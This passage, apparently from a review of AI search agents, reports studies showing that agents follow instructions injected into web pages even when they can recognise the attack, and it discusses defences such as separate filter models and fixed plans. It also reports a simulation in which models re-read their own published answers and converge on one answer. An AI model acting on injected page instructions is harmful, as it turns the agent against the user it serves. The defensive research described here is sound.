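A model may follow an injected instruction even if it can recognise the attack. In 74% of the cases where a model in *BrowseSafe++* followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page in a separate test. Dong and colleagues found a similar gap. Reminding agents that some sites are unreliable barely helped, but using GPT-4.1-mini as a separate filter cut successful attacks by about half. This suggests using a separate model call to check pages for attacks. Similarly, agents stopped useless searches more reliably when the harness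 enforced the rule.

Another approach is to set the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted, so that no page can change it. This can protect actions such as sending an email. But Luo and colleagues point out that it can't protect the research itself, because a search agent has to change its plan based on what it reads.

### When the results are the model's own writing

Pages can also steer an agent without an attacker. If people publish a model's answers as articles, the model may later retrieve its own writing as if it were an outside source. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They started with real web pages, had a model answer a question ten times, turned one or more answers into articles, and used those articles as sources in the next round.

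In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. One question was about the best streamers on Twitch, a live video site. At first, the ten answers named different people, but after five rounds they all named the same ones, and some streamers who had appeared often at the start were missing. In a control without the model's own articles, the answers stayed varied. The models also cited their own articles more often than other pages of similar quality.

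Druck and Smith work for Graphite, which has a commercial interest in the subject because it advises businesses on how to become more visible in AI search. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* adds that the study doesn't show that real AI search is collapsing, and that people want the same correct answer every time they ask a factual question. The simulations also left out the new pages that other people would keep publishing. In two of the three designs, the model received its own articles automatically instead of through a search. None of the designs let the model choose its own queries, so it's unknown whether a search loop would make the problem worse or find enough other sources to avoid it.

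Graphite's *AI Search Collapse* estimates that 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited for the study's questions in January 2026 were at least partly AI-written, and 42.7% in June. An automatic detector produced these figures, which include text from any model, whereas the simulations tested what happens when a model reads articles based on its own answers.
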